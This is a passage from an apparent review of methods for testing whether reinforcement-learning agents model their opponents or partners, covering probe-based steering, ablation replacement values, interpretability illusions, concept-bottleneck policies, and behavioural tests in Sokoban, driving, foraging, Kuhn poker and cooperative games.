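The clearest success with this kind of edit involves an agent's own plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a single-player puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. Each of the network's three recurrent layers keeps 32 activations for every square, so a researcher can edit what the network encodes about a single square.

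Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would step onto each square and, if so, from which direction it would next do so. A second set predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off each square. Both sets did far better than probes trained on the raw observation.

They then built levels with a short route and a long route to the same solution. The agent normally took the short one. To make it take the long one, they added probe weights to the activations of particular squares:

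g′ = g + w_k,

where g holds the 32 activations for a square and w_k is the probe's weight vector for class k. At every step, they added the "never" vector to squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent (or the box) had moved that way. The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

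The experiment used 200 levels of each type, made from 25 original designs by rotation and reflection. The control used weights from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives average success rates over five probes, with the standard deviation for the random probes in brackets.

| Edited layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
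|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (5.4) |

The agent had to follow a worse plan to the end and still solve the puzzle, which general damage to the network would be unlikely to produce. In the examples Bush and colleagues illustrate, the decoded plan also changed to the long route. Random vectors changed the agent's route surprisingly often, and their success varied enormously between draws. Perhaps some of them discouraged the agent from taking the short route, which left only the long one. Comparing the trained probes with only one random vector could therefore have made them look much better or much worse than they were.

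### A partner's corridor and an unchanged route

Cao (2026) tried to extend this approach to a second agent in a single-author blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* Nobody seems to have replicated the experiment. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9 × 7 board and must reach separate goals at the ends of three corridors. Each agent sees its own goal but not its partner's, and both lose reward if they enter a bottleneck together. The network is recurrent and similar to the Sokoban agent's.

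Linear probes on one agent's memory predicted the partner's corridor with a macro-F1 of 0.344 at the first step, about chance, and 0.903 by step five. (F1 combines the share of true cases a probe finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and macro-F1 averages this over the three corridors.) Cao then scaled the probe's weight vector to the length of the agent's memory state and added it to that state during live episodes. The action probabilities shifted slightly at the step when the vector was added, but the agent didn't change its route. Only the vector for the right corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, producing a KL divergence 1.35 times as large.

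Cao treated the high probe score as proof that the memory contains recoverable information about the partner's intent. This claim concerns only whether the information can be decoded, and the evidence for it is incomplete. By step five on such a small board, the partner's position may already reveal its corridor, and Cao reports no probe on the raw observation to check this. The two agents also shared network weights, so Cao notes that any decodable intent could be an artefact of the shared parameters and plans to train separate networks.

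The failed injection is also hard to interpret because the game may not require the agent to react. Each agent's assigned goal stays the same whichever corridor its partner takes, and the partner's corridor matters mainly when the two might collide. An agent could therefore know where its partner was going and still take the same route.

Cao ran a similar test in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, on a network that compresses the whole kitchen into 64 activations. Injecting the probe's vector for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but Cao couldn't tell whether the agent had acted on a mistaken idea about dishes or the injection had just disrupted its play.

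### Other vehicles in a driving network

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) directly edited estimates of other agents. They studied a policy trained to imitate recorded driving, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, an existing model that predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. Their probes predicted which of 64 squares around the car another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

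The probes on the networks' activations usually beat probes on the raw input, but not by much. With the most training data, the gain in macro-F1 was 0.061 at one second and 0.016 at four seconds for the imitation policy, and 0.056 and −0.008 for the reinforcement-learning policy. Probe scores for the imitation policy stayed below 0.10. Probes for the car's own future position did much better, scoring above 0.50 for the same policy. When cars were about to crash, the probe's signal for the nearby vehicle became strong only in the last second or so, too late to avoid the crash.

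Jeon and colleagues also removed surrounding vehicles at random from 10,000 recorded scenes. When all the other vehicles were removed, the policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, although driving should have been easier. The policies evidently depend on the presence of other vehicles, but this doesn't show that they predict what those vehicles will do. The training data had no scenes with a single car, so an empty road may have been unfamiliar.

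The main test changed one vehicle's predicted position. In an early layer, each vehicle has its own 128 activations, g_o. Jeon and colleagues added the probe's weights for a new position l, averaged over a set S of prediction times:

g′_o = g_o + (α/|S|) Σ_s w_l^s.

In some cases the researchers placed the other vehicle in the car's path to see whether the car's plan would avoid it. In others they corrected a wrong prediction to see whether the plan would improve. The table gives the number of hand-labelled cases in which the plan changed as intended.

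| Model | Conflict created | Wrong prediction corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The imitation policy's plan changed route in 20 of 23 cases where it should have, but sped up in only 4 of 15.

These plans came from a second probe, which read the car's future positions from a later layer. The results are good evidence that information about one vehicle affects what a later layer encodes about the car itself, but Jeon and colleagues didn't show the edited policies driving differently, so the final actions may not have changed. They also compared the edits with random labels in only a few illustrated examples, where some random labels left the plan as it was and one made it zigzag. Without a success rate for random labels, we can't tell how much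 of the roughly 60% comes from the meaning of the edit.

The reinforcement-learning policy receives only the current time step, so it can't learn a particular driver's habits from earlier behaviour. Its estimate of where a vehicle will go may be useful for driving, but it isn't an opponent model built from that driver's past behaviour.

Zhang's *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* reports a related result for two networks that simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Shifting their hidden states along probe directions changed their predictions correspondingly. These networks predict what will happen in the game, so the result doesn't show how an agent would act on the edited state.

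### Why a failed edit proves little

Cao's explanation for the failed injection is that the probe finds a direction that predicts the partner's corridor well, but the policy may use a different one. Suppose the next layer reads the partner's corridor along a direction u, which has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the steering vector. A steering vector of length 10 then moves the activation only 2 units along u. The estimate could therefore be essential to the agent's play even though the edit barely changes how the agent plays.

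This problem is probably common, since Mehrafarin and Konstas's probe weights also pointed in a very different direction from the activation pattern those weights detected. An easy remedy is to steer along the difference between the average activations for the two goals, as well as along the probe's weights.

The network may also recompute the original value after the edit. Baldwin found signs of this in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, an early study of a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Baldwin generated games in which a player favoured one corner of the board, choosing the legal move closest to it 80% of the time. A probe on a network trained on these games identified the favourite corner with 99% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 93% on a network trained on unbiased games, because the corner can mostly be inferred from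 the pieces on the board.

Steering the network towards a different corner sometimes changed its most likely move, but Baldwin never got rid of the old preference, and couldn't reverse it from the top left to the bottom right. Stronger steering made all moves, legal or illegal, about equally likely. Steering also disturbed the network's encoding of the board, which returned to the true position in later layers. The full list of moves was still in the input, so the network could presumably infer the player's preference from it again.

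Edits to the board worked very well on the same network. Flipping a few pieces in its activations at a single layer made it predict the moves that would be legal in the new position. The same method did not fully control another variable, even though a probe could decode that variable almost perfectly.

Before concluding that an agent doesn't use an estimate, the researcher should try edits of several strengths and, as with a deletion, test several layers, repeat the edit at every step and refit the probe.

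With a recurrent agent, a better option is to replace the entire memory with one recorded in a different episode. In the corridor game, the memory is the agent's only link to earlier rounds, so replacing all of it at the start of a round has exactly the same effect as giving the agent the other history, whichever directions in the memory the policy uses. If the agent's choice doesn't change, those earlier rounds don't affect that choice in that situation. If it does change, the researcher can search for the part of the memory responsible.

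### Why a successful edit can mislead

An edit can put the network in a state that no real game would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations for one kind of situation fill a disc of radius r. Copying the first coordinate of the point (r, 0) into the point (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from its centre. They also found that three common editing methods move activations away from their normal range in real language models.

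An abnormal state can be harmless if the rest of the network ignores the difference. But it may also activate a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs, and that pathway can produce the predicted answer. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being tested. The choice of pathway may not matter to someone who only wants to control an agent, but it matters to someone testing whether the agent models its opponent.

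Makelov and colleagues illustrate this problem with a tiny network. It turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output equals x. The first activation has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so they call it dormant.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the third activation gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. But swapping along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two activations, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is still 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This edit used variation in the first activation, which has no effect on the output, to change the second, which is normally zero.

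They found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2. The model had to finish sentences that mention two people and then repeat one name, and the right answer was the other name. They trained a direction in one layer to carry the order of the two names. Swapping the layer's activity along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although swapping the whole layer's activity slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. The same check on a direction in the residual stream, the main channel between the model's layers, only lowered the effect from 140.7% to 127.5%, and they regard that direction as a genuine finding.

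In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this check also rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, the third activation carries the signal, and Makelov and colleagues call it faithful. But if we remove the part of its direction that can't affect the output and swap along what remains, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. By the same standard, the faithful direction would also be an illusion. Wu and colleagues see such cases as facts about the network's geometry. The GPT-2 swap changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they take as a failure to find any relevant structure.

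Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure by arguing that several components can share a signal, so one of them may matter without changing the answer by itself. They had also acknowledged that the labels "illusory" and "faithful" are artificial in the tiny network, because rotating its hidden layer would make the illusory direction play the role of the faithful one. They argue that in a real network, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

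The tiny network therefore can't settle the dispute, but the comparison with the whole layer in GPT-2 is hard to dismiss. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain why in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that if you split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. So if one part has a larger effect than the whole, the other parts must have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In GPT-2, the learned direction had an effect of 46.7% and the whole layer −8%, so the rest of the layer must have contributed roughly −55%. These effects largely cancel when the network runs normally.

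Training can favour this kind of direction. On CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, instead of rewarding larger effects. They recommend comparing every learned edit with a swap of the whole state at the same place. In the corridor game, if swapping the agent's entire memory sends it left in 40% of rounds and editing a trained direction does so in 90%, much of the direction's effect probably comes from how it was trained.

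In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) tested the danger by planting hidden pathways in language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before. But on a task involving gender, when Liu trained DAS with one type of pathway present, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. To check for this problem, Liu proposes holding later parts of the network within the range they show in natural runs with the same output, then measuring how much of the edit's effect disappears.

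Even an edit that stays within the normal range can change more than the researcher intended. When Baldwin flipped the piece on one corner square in the Othello network's activations, the edit also flipped a neighbouring piece. The network then gave a low probability to a move that was legal in the intended position. Editing an agent's estimate of a rival's goal might likewise change the agent's own plan or its estimate of the rival's position. The researcher can check by probing for those variables before and after the edit.

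### Variables that researchers can steer but not decode

Nadaf found that language models can respond to steering even when the answer isn't decodable, so a failed probe may not be a good reason to skip steering. Nadaf tested 12 word tasks on each of six models. Each steering vector was the difference between a model's average activations on prompts with worked examples of a task and on prompts without them.

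In 10 of the 72 combinations, adding the vector raised accuracy on the task above 10%, even though the model's own output layer, applied to the activations at each intermediate layer, ranked the right answer among its top ten guesses no more than 10% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer recovered the answer in five of these cases, but no decoder Nadaf tried recovered it in the other five. Only three combinations showed the opposite pattern, in which the answer could be decoded but the model couldn't be steered towards it.

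The vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. When Nadaf translated the vectors into words using the model's output layer, the results were incoherent, even for vectors that worked very well. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions to carry out a computation, not the answers themselves. The activations used for decoding also came from runs without steering, so in some cases the model may not have worked out the answer until the vector prompted it to.

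Steering an agent may work even when its rival's goal can't be decoded, but successful steering doesn't prove that the agent was already estimating that goal. A steering vector might make the agent avoid the left corridor by triggering a general habit of going right. The test with reversed prizes would reveal such a habit.

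## Agents built with an explicit estimate of the other agent

Cao's injected vector may have failed only because it missed the place where the policy reads its partner's corridor. This doubt doesn't arise for agents whose designers add a module that predicts the other agent and passes the prediction to the policy. Researchers know where the estimate is and can switch it off or overwrite it.

The usual evidence for an opponent-modelling module is that agents with it do better than agents without it. In the pursuit-evasion game of *Strategic Communication under Threat* (2025), the contest was nearly even (47% to 53%) when neither side had the module, and whichever side received one gained an advantage. Without its opponent model, the cyber-defence agent in *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) did 16 points worse against an attacker that probes and withdraws, and 10 points worse against another type of attacker.

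But an agent without the module has also learned under different conditions. The module may supply useful information during play, or it may only have helped the policy to learn. Comparing the two trained agents can't separate these benefits.

### Foraging in the fog

Petran and Edelkamp, in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (conference date May 2027), separated them by switching the module off after training. Two agents compete for food on an 11 × 11 grid with walls, and each piece is worth one point. An agent sees only squares within a distance of two in thick fog and five in thin fog. Most of the results below come from a sparse map with seven pieces of food, where two equally good players would average 3.5 points each.

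The baseline agent is a Q-network, which estimates the future reward from each possible move. A second agent uses the same network with one extra input, a heatmap giving the probability that the opponent is heading for each of the 121 squares. A transformer produces the heatmap from up to 50 past observations and the changes between them, such as the opponent vanishing into the fog. The transformer's training label for each step, assigned after the game, is the square where the opponent next ate.

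Petran and Edelkamp trained both agents with two kinds of learning target. A one-step target adds the next reward to the network's own estimate of what follows:

y = rₜ + γQ(next state),

where γ, here 0.985, discounts later rewards. Three-step targets use three actual rewards before turning to the estimate, so news of a meal spreads to earlier moves faster. One-step training was unstable for the baseline. In thin fog on the sparse map, all three of its training runs ended at only 1.3 to 1.6 points per game. The agent with the heatmap never collapsed.

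The blindfold test sets every square of the heatmap to zero after training. The table gives the agent's advantage over the baseline in points per game. The greedy opponent, which both agents trained against, goes for the nearest food and gives up if it estimates that the agent is closer. The simple opponent picks a piece of food at random and sticks with it. The tracker sees the whole board and, of the food it can reach before the agent, goes for the piece nearest the agent.

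| Opponent | Fog | Training targets | Advantage with heatmap | Advantage with heatmap zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | thick | three-step | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy | thin | three-step | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Simple | thick | three-step | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Simple | thin | three-step | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | thick | three-step | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Greedy | thin | one-step | +1.50 | +0.84 |
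| Tracker | thick | one-step | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Tracker | thin | one-step | +1.13 | +0.87 |

With three-step targets, where the baseline also trained well, the advantage came from using the heatmap during play. Zeroing the heatmap removed the whole advantage in five of the six combinations of opponent and fog. Against the greedy opponent, zeroing it made the agent do 1.10 points worse in thick fog and 0.48 points worse in thin fog, as we would expect if the agent relied on the heatmap more when it could see less.

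With one-step targets, the agent kept some of its advantage against every opponent when the heatmap was withheld. Against the tracker in thick fog, it scored 2.10 points with or without the heatmap, so whatever the module had contributed was already in the Q-network's weights. The heatmap plausibly helps during training by accounting for some of the noise in the learning targets. Food is worth less if a rival will get there first, so without a prediction of the rival's destination, similar observations sometimes lead to a point and sometimes to nothing.

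### Why predicting a tracker adds little

The agent can't see a forager's destination through the fog, but the forager's movements gradually reveal it. The tracker's destination depends on the agent's own position, which the agent already knows. Petran and Edelkamp therefore argue that predicting the tracker is redundant with self-knowledge. In terms of conditional probing, the prediction adds little once the baseline includes the agent's own position.

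The redundancy is only partial, because the agent needs the tracker's position to know which food the tracker can reach first. Petran and Edelkamp use this to explain why, with three-step targets in thick fog, the blindfold still lowered the agent's score against the tracker by 0.37 points.

Poor predictions could also explain the heatmap's small value here, since the transformer trained on games with greedy and simple opponents but never with a tracker. Training the transformer on tracker games and repeating the blindfold would show which explanation is right.

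### What the blindfold leaves open

Each result comes from three training runs, and several have a spread as large as the effect. For example, the advantage of 0.12 over the tracker has a standard deviation of 0.39. The +0.52 that remained with the blindfold comes from only two pairs of runs, because Petran and Edelkamp excluded a run in which the baseline collapsed.

Zeroing the heatmap removes information, but it also gives the network an input it never received in training, because the 121 probabilities always add up to 1. Even a completely uncertain heatmap would have about 0.008 on every square. With its heatmap zeroed in thick fog, the agent scored almost half a point less than a baseline that had never had a heatmap. It may have failed to learn the habits that the baseline relies on, or it may have treated the zeros as a sign that no rival was coming for any of the food.

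The baseline also lacks the observation history that the transformer summarises. When Petran and Edelkamp gave both agents a map of estimated food and opponent positions, the average advantage fell from 0.96 to 0.04 in thin fog, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog. So a record of positions can replace the heatmap when the fog is thin. The steadier training could also come from any well-organised summary of the past, and Petran and Edelkamp say they haven't isolated the cause.

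### An estimate that the policy ignored

In preliminary runs, Petran and Edelkamp trained the transformer and the Q-network together from scratch. The early heatmaps were no better than noise, so the Q-network learned to give them almost no weight, and it rarely started using them later. For the main experiments, they therefore trained the transformer on recorded games first.

The transformer has its own learning signal, so its heatmap can keep improving after the Q-network has stopped using it. A probe on the heatmap could then decode the opponent's destination very well, even though the agent ignores the heatmap when it plays. Petran and Edelkamp give no figures for these runs, but the runs are a real example of an estimate that is available and unused.

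Other recent designs have a similar gap between the estimate and the policy. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti et al., 2026) trains four encoders to predict the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, future states of the game and the agent's own future rewards. The policy's learning signal doesn't reach these encoders. A linear probe on their output identified which opponent the agent was facing more accurately than a probe on an untrained encoder did. This shows that the encoders learned to distinguish opponents through their prediction tasks, but it doesn't show what the policy does with that information.

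Each encoder's importance score is its signal multiplied by the gradient, given as a percentage of the total. Each encoder's share was generally between 10% and 45%. But the shares add up to 100% however much the policy depends on the combined estimate, so measuring that dependence would still require a blindfold test.

### Policies that must act through named predictions

A designer can make the estimate the policy's only input so that the policy cannot bypass it. Two studies from 2023 did this with concept-bottleneck policies, in which one part of the network predicts named features, called concepts, and the rest chooses an action from those predictions.

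*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) trains a team of defenders in a game of tag. The attackers try to reach a goal by sweeping left, sweeping right or moving at random. The defenders' network predicts the attackers' strategy, which attacker to pursue, whether that attacker is within range, and each attacker's relative orientation and position. The table gives the defenders' win rate when they act on their own predictions and when the researchers replace wrong predictions with the true values.

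| Game | Own predictions | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Two against two, simulated | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Three against three, simulated | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Five against five, simulated | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Two against two, real robots | 0.25 | 0.95 |

Only the improvement on the robots was statistically significant, and it comes from 20 games. The defenders already predicted the strategy correctly about 93% of the time, so there was little to correct, and the tiny change in the first row doesn't mean that they ignore the predictions. Overwriting the predictions with true values measures how much the errors reduced performance. Testing whether the defenders use the predictions requires overwriting them with false values.

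Zabounidis and colleagues also changed agents' predictions in simulation. When they fixed the predicted strategy at "left" or "right", the defenders moved to that side to intercept. Setting the range prediction to "within range" made the defenders try to tag far more often, and forcing both defenders to pursue the same attacker lowered their win rate. The strategy result is the most relevant to opponent modelling, because an attacker's strategy is hidden and the defenders' response matched the predicted strategy.

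Most of the gain on the robots came from correcting the network's estimates of orientation and position, which are visible in the defenders' observations, rather than its estimates of hidden strategies. Correcting only orientation and position raised the win rate to 0.80, whereas correcting everything else left it at 0.20. Correcting everything except strategy gave 0.60, which suggests that strategy mattered as well, though these figures also come from few games.

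A second version of the policy had an extra channel that carried unlabelled information past the predictions. On the robots, correcting its predictions didn't help, and its win rate went from 0.10 to 0.00. Zabounidis and colleagues suspect that the extra channel carried errors they couldn't correct. The channel also made the predictions a less complete account of the information the policy used.

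### Finding out whether partners coordinate

Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, tested whether partners depend on each other by overwriting everything an agent predicted about its partner. In a kitchen with ingredients and tools on both sides, some pairs divided the work, with one agent fetching tomatoes while the other delivered soup. In other pairs, each agent worked separately on its own side. The edit made the reward collapse for pairs that divided the work, but didn't hurt pairs whose agents worked separately. In a kitchen where the agents had to pass items across a counter, the same edit brought the reward close to zero for every policy.

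Grupen then overwrote one prediction at a time and found that coordination depended only on the prediction of the partner's orientation. When Grupen trained new agents without a concept for orientation, their coordination depended instead on whether the partner was carrying soup. Both cues are visible, so the results show that the agents condition their actions on their partners, but not that they infer anything hidden about them.

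A fall in reward can also come from an accident. In a game where agents pick apples and clean a river, overwriting one agent's predictions about pollution or about a second agent made that agent collide with a third. The rewards of the two that collided fell together, as if they had been coordinating, although neither was using its predictions about the other.

The concept names may also be misleading. A network can encode extra information in the exact values of its predictions, so a prediction labelled "orientation" can also reflect something else. To test this, Grupen replaced all the predictions with the true values. The reward fell only slightly, so the extra information can't have contributed much.

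### What to put in place of the estimate

Each of these tests has to replace the estimate with some other value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a network. The common alternatives are the average value over many inputs and a resampled value, taken from another input chosen at random. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), both alternatives delete only the information that varies between inputs. With a heatmap, for example, the average would still show where opponents usually go.

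Suppose an opponent goes for the left food in 70% of games and the right food in 30%, and the agent scores a point by choosing the other food. With a perfect estimate, the agent always scores. If we replace the estimate with its average across games, the agent always goes right and scores in 70% of games. No agent could do better without information about the particular game, so the estimate adds an average of 0.30 points per game.

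If we use an estimate from another game, the agent scores only when the opponents in both games have the same destination, which happens in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. The loss is 0.42 points, of which 0.12 comes from giving the agent wrong information. If we replace the estimate with zeros, the result depends on how the network responds to an input it has never seen.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two sources of damage deletion and spoofing. They propose replacing a component with the constant a* that does the least harm:

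a* = argminₐ E[L(M(x, a), M(x))].

Here M(x) is the network's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, so any additional damage from another method must come from spoofing. In a test on the language model GPT-2, for the median component, the loss from the best constant was 11% of the loss from zeros, 33% of the loss from averages and 18% of the loss from resampling.

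Replacing the rest of a model with zeros can also make a component look better than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept a small part of a language model and replaced everything else. The model still made its original prediction in 33% of cases with zeros but only 3% with resampled values, because the zeros also removed components that had made that prediction less likely.

The next step for the fog experiment is to repeat the blindfold with the average heatmap, the best constant heatmap and heatmaps from other games at the same step. If even the best constant heatmap lowers the score by about a point, the agent needs the information. Giving the agent a heatmap that points to the wrong food would then test whether it follows the heatmap.

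In a related check, Grupen replaced the network's estimate of the partner's orientation with its average output for the direction the partner faced most often, then assigned the same values to each of the other directions. The reward fell whether or not the agent was used to the replacement direction, so an unfamiliar input is unlikely to have caused the fall.

### Networks without a module

Researchers sometimes train a network with no separate opponent module on an extra task, such as predicting the opponent's cards. If the agent then plays better, the task may have helped in training by teaching the network generally useful features that have nothing to do with estimating this opponent. To test whether the agent uses the decoded information, the researcher still has to remove it during play.

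The replacement value matters just as much in an ordinary network. Deleting a probe's direction sets the activation to zero along that direction, which may be far from the usual value, whereas LEACE keeps the overall average unchanged. Liu cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates include interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations, which is another reason to prefer replacements close to the usual values.

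Researchers can check these methods on agents with a module for estimating the opponent, because they already know whether those agents use the estimate. Petran and Edelkamp's agent with three-step targets relied on its heatmap in thick fog, so erasing the opponent's destination from its later layers should hurt its play there. The agent that trained with its transformer from scratch is a negative control. A probe may decode the destination from its heatmap, but erasing the heatmap should change almost nothing. If a method finds that both agents use the information, researchers can't trust it on a network where the answer is unknown.

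## Behaviour that separates modelling from reactive exploitation

Erasing, steering and blindfolding all require access to an agent's internals. Without that access, researchers have to rely on the agent's choices. Its winnings are weak evidence of opponent modelling, since an equilibrium player, a reactive exploiter and an opponent modeller can all beat the same opponents. But researchers can choose the opponents, the history and the stakes to create situations in which the three would act differently.

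### One decision in Kuhn poker

Suppose the agent plays second in Kuhn's three-card poker, holds Q and faces a bet. Calling risks one chip to win three. If the opponent holds J with probability p, calling earns 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 more chips than folding on average, so it breaks even at p = 1/4.

Suppose two scripted opponents always bet with K and never with Q, but bet with J at different rates. The frequent bluffer bets with J half the time, so the probability that it holds J after a bet is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3, and the agent should call. The rare bluffer bets with J one time in ten, so the probability is 0.1/1.1 = 1/11, and the agent should fold.

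| Agent | Calls against frequent bluffer | Calls against rare bluffer | Average gain over folding (frequent / rare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 | +0.11 / −0.21 |
| Trained only against the frequent bluffer | always | always | +0.33 / −0.64 |
| Modeller, after many hands | always | never | +0.33 / 0 |

You can't identify the modeller from a single column. An agent without memory that trained against an even mix of the two opponents would always fold, because the bettor holds J in only 3/13 of the bets it faces. It would then play perfectly against the rare bluffer without knowing anything about that opponent. Only a difference between the same agent's calling rates against the two opponents shows that it responds to who is betting.

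The modeller's calling rate should also change predictably. Suppose both players show their cards after every hand, and the modeller initially considers the two opponents equally likely. Each bet with J multiplies the odds that the opponent is the frequent bluffer by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each pass with J multiplies them by 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. Hands in which the opponent held Q or K don't change the odds, because the two opponents play those cards identically. Calling with Q becomes correct when the odds exceed 1.4 to 1, so the modeller folds at first (1 to 1) and calls after seeing one bluff (5 to 1). It still calls if the opponent then passes with J twice (1.5 to 1), but folds again after a third pass (0.86 to 1).

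Payoff is a much cruder measure. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, trained a Kuhn poker player that received a numerical summary of its opponent's policy. It won 0.472 per hand against a population of untrained networks, and perfect best responses would have won 0.485. A control player that received random numbers instead won 0.412, though this varied a lot between training runs. A player with no information about its particular opponent could therefore still win about 85% of the maximum, probably because most opponents in that population make similar mistakes. The gap was a larger share of the maximum against a population of trained opponents, where the summary raised winnings from 0.038 to 0.085, out of a possible 0.179.

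### The same situation after a different past

The most direct test puts the agent in the same visible situation after different histories. For example, it holds Q and faces a bet each time, and only the opponent's play in earlier hands varies. If the agent models its opponent, its calling rate will depend on those earlier hands, which can't happen with a policy that has no memory.

A reactive policy with a little memory is harder to rule out. Suppose an agent calls whenever the opponent bet the last time it held J. It will call half the time against the frequent bluffer and a tenth of the time against the rare one, which looks like modelling. The researcher can expose this rule with histories that end the same way. If the opponent bet with J four times and then passed with it once, the odds are about 350 to 1 in favour of the frequent bluffer, and a modeller calls. If it passed with J five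 times, the odds are about 19 to 1 in favour of the rare bluffer, and a modeller folds. The reactive agent folds in both cases, because the opponent passed the last time it held J.

Histories can also differ in ways unrelated to the opponent's habits. One may be longer than another, or leave the agent with fewer chips. The researcher should match histories on length and chip count. If this requires choosing the agent's moves for it, they should be moves it would often have made anyway, because otherwise its memory may be in a state that never occurs in real play.

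In a variant of this test, the researcher resets the agent's memory to its value at the start of a match just before the decision, leaving the cards and the bet in view. An agent that models its opponent will go back to how it plays the first hand, and will need the same amount of evidence as before to adapt again. A policy that responds only to the current hand won't be affected. Murgoci and colleagues did something similar when they masked their poker agent's record of earlier hands.

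Erasing an agent's memory removes more than its estimate of the opponent. An agent that forgets where it saw food will do worse even if it has always ignored its opponent. Replacing the memory with one from a match on the same board against a different opponent avoids most of this problem, because the replacement still contains information about the board.

### Opponents the agent has never met

A modeller should cope with opponents it didn't train against, whereas a reactive exploiter will repeat whatever worked in training. Matiisen and colleagues ran a test of this kind by replacing an agent's partners with programs that went to fixed landmarks. The new opponents must have something hidden for the agent to infer, so Petran and Edelkamp's tracker, whose destination depended largely on the agent's own position, would be a poor choice.

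In *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*, Ostrow, Yang and Seo tested a recurrent network against unfamiliar opponents in repeated matching pennies. Each player chooses one of two options, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The network has a recurrent memory of 128 activations. At each step it receives only its own last choice and whether it won, so its current observation doesn't identify the opponent.

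The network trained against 310 scripted opponents, switching between them at random every 150 steps. Some repeated a fixed pattern, some chose by a weighted combination of recent choices and results, and one looked for biases in the network's play. Ostrow and colleagues then added five new kinds of opponent, such as players that copy the network's choice from a few steps earlier and players that learn from reward. The network did about as well against each new kind as networks trained specifically on that kind.

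This is good evidence that the network adapts during play, since its weights were fixed and it had no other way to tell the opponents apart. The evidence is weaker for opponents that detect biases, because the best strategy against them is to choose at random, which requires no estimate of the opponent.

The network also seems to have treated most of the new opponents as familiar ones. Ostrow and colleagues compared its average memory state for each new opponent with its states for training opponents. For 129 of the 193 new opponents, the state was very close to that of a known one, and they infer that the network reused a strategy it had already learned. They classified 42 others as extrapolation because the states were far from those for any known opponent and for the best-fitting weighted-combination opponent. They chose the cut-off distance themselves, though they say later results don't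 depend on its exact value. Recognising that a new opponent plays like a familiar one can be a form of opponent modelling, but it doesn't test whether the agent can deal with really new behaviour. Researchers should work out how well the agent could do by choosing the best of its existing responses, and look at opponents for which that isn't enough.

### Strangers as partners in Yōkai

Cooperation with strangers is a demanding test because partners who train together can develop private conventions. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and Bulling, 2025) studies this in a card game where players must group face-down cards by colour without talking. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in private, moves one card, and then reveals or places a hint card that narrows down a card's colour. Instead of looking, a player can end the game early, which earns far more if the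 cards are correctly grouped but loses the game if they aren't.

A player who ends the game early usually hasn't seen every card, so it has to infer some colours from its partner's moves. If the partner looks at two cards and puts one beside the other, the cards are probably the same colour.

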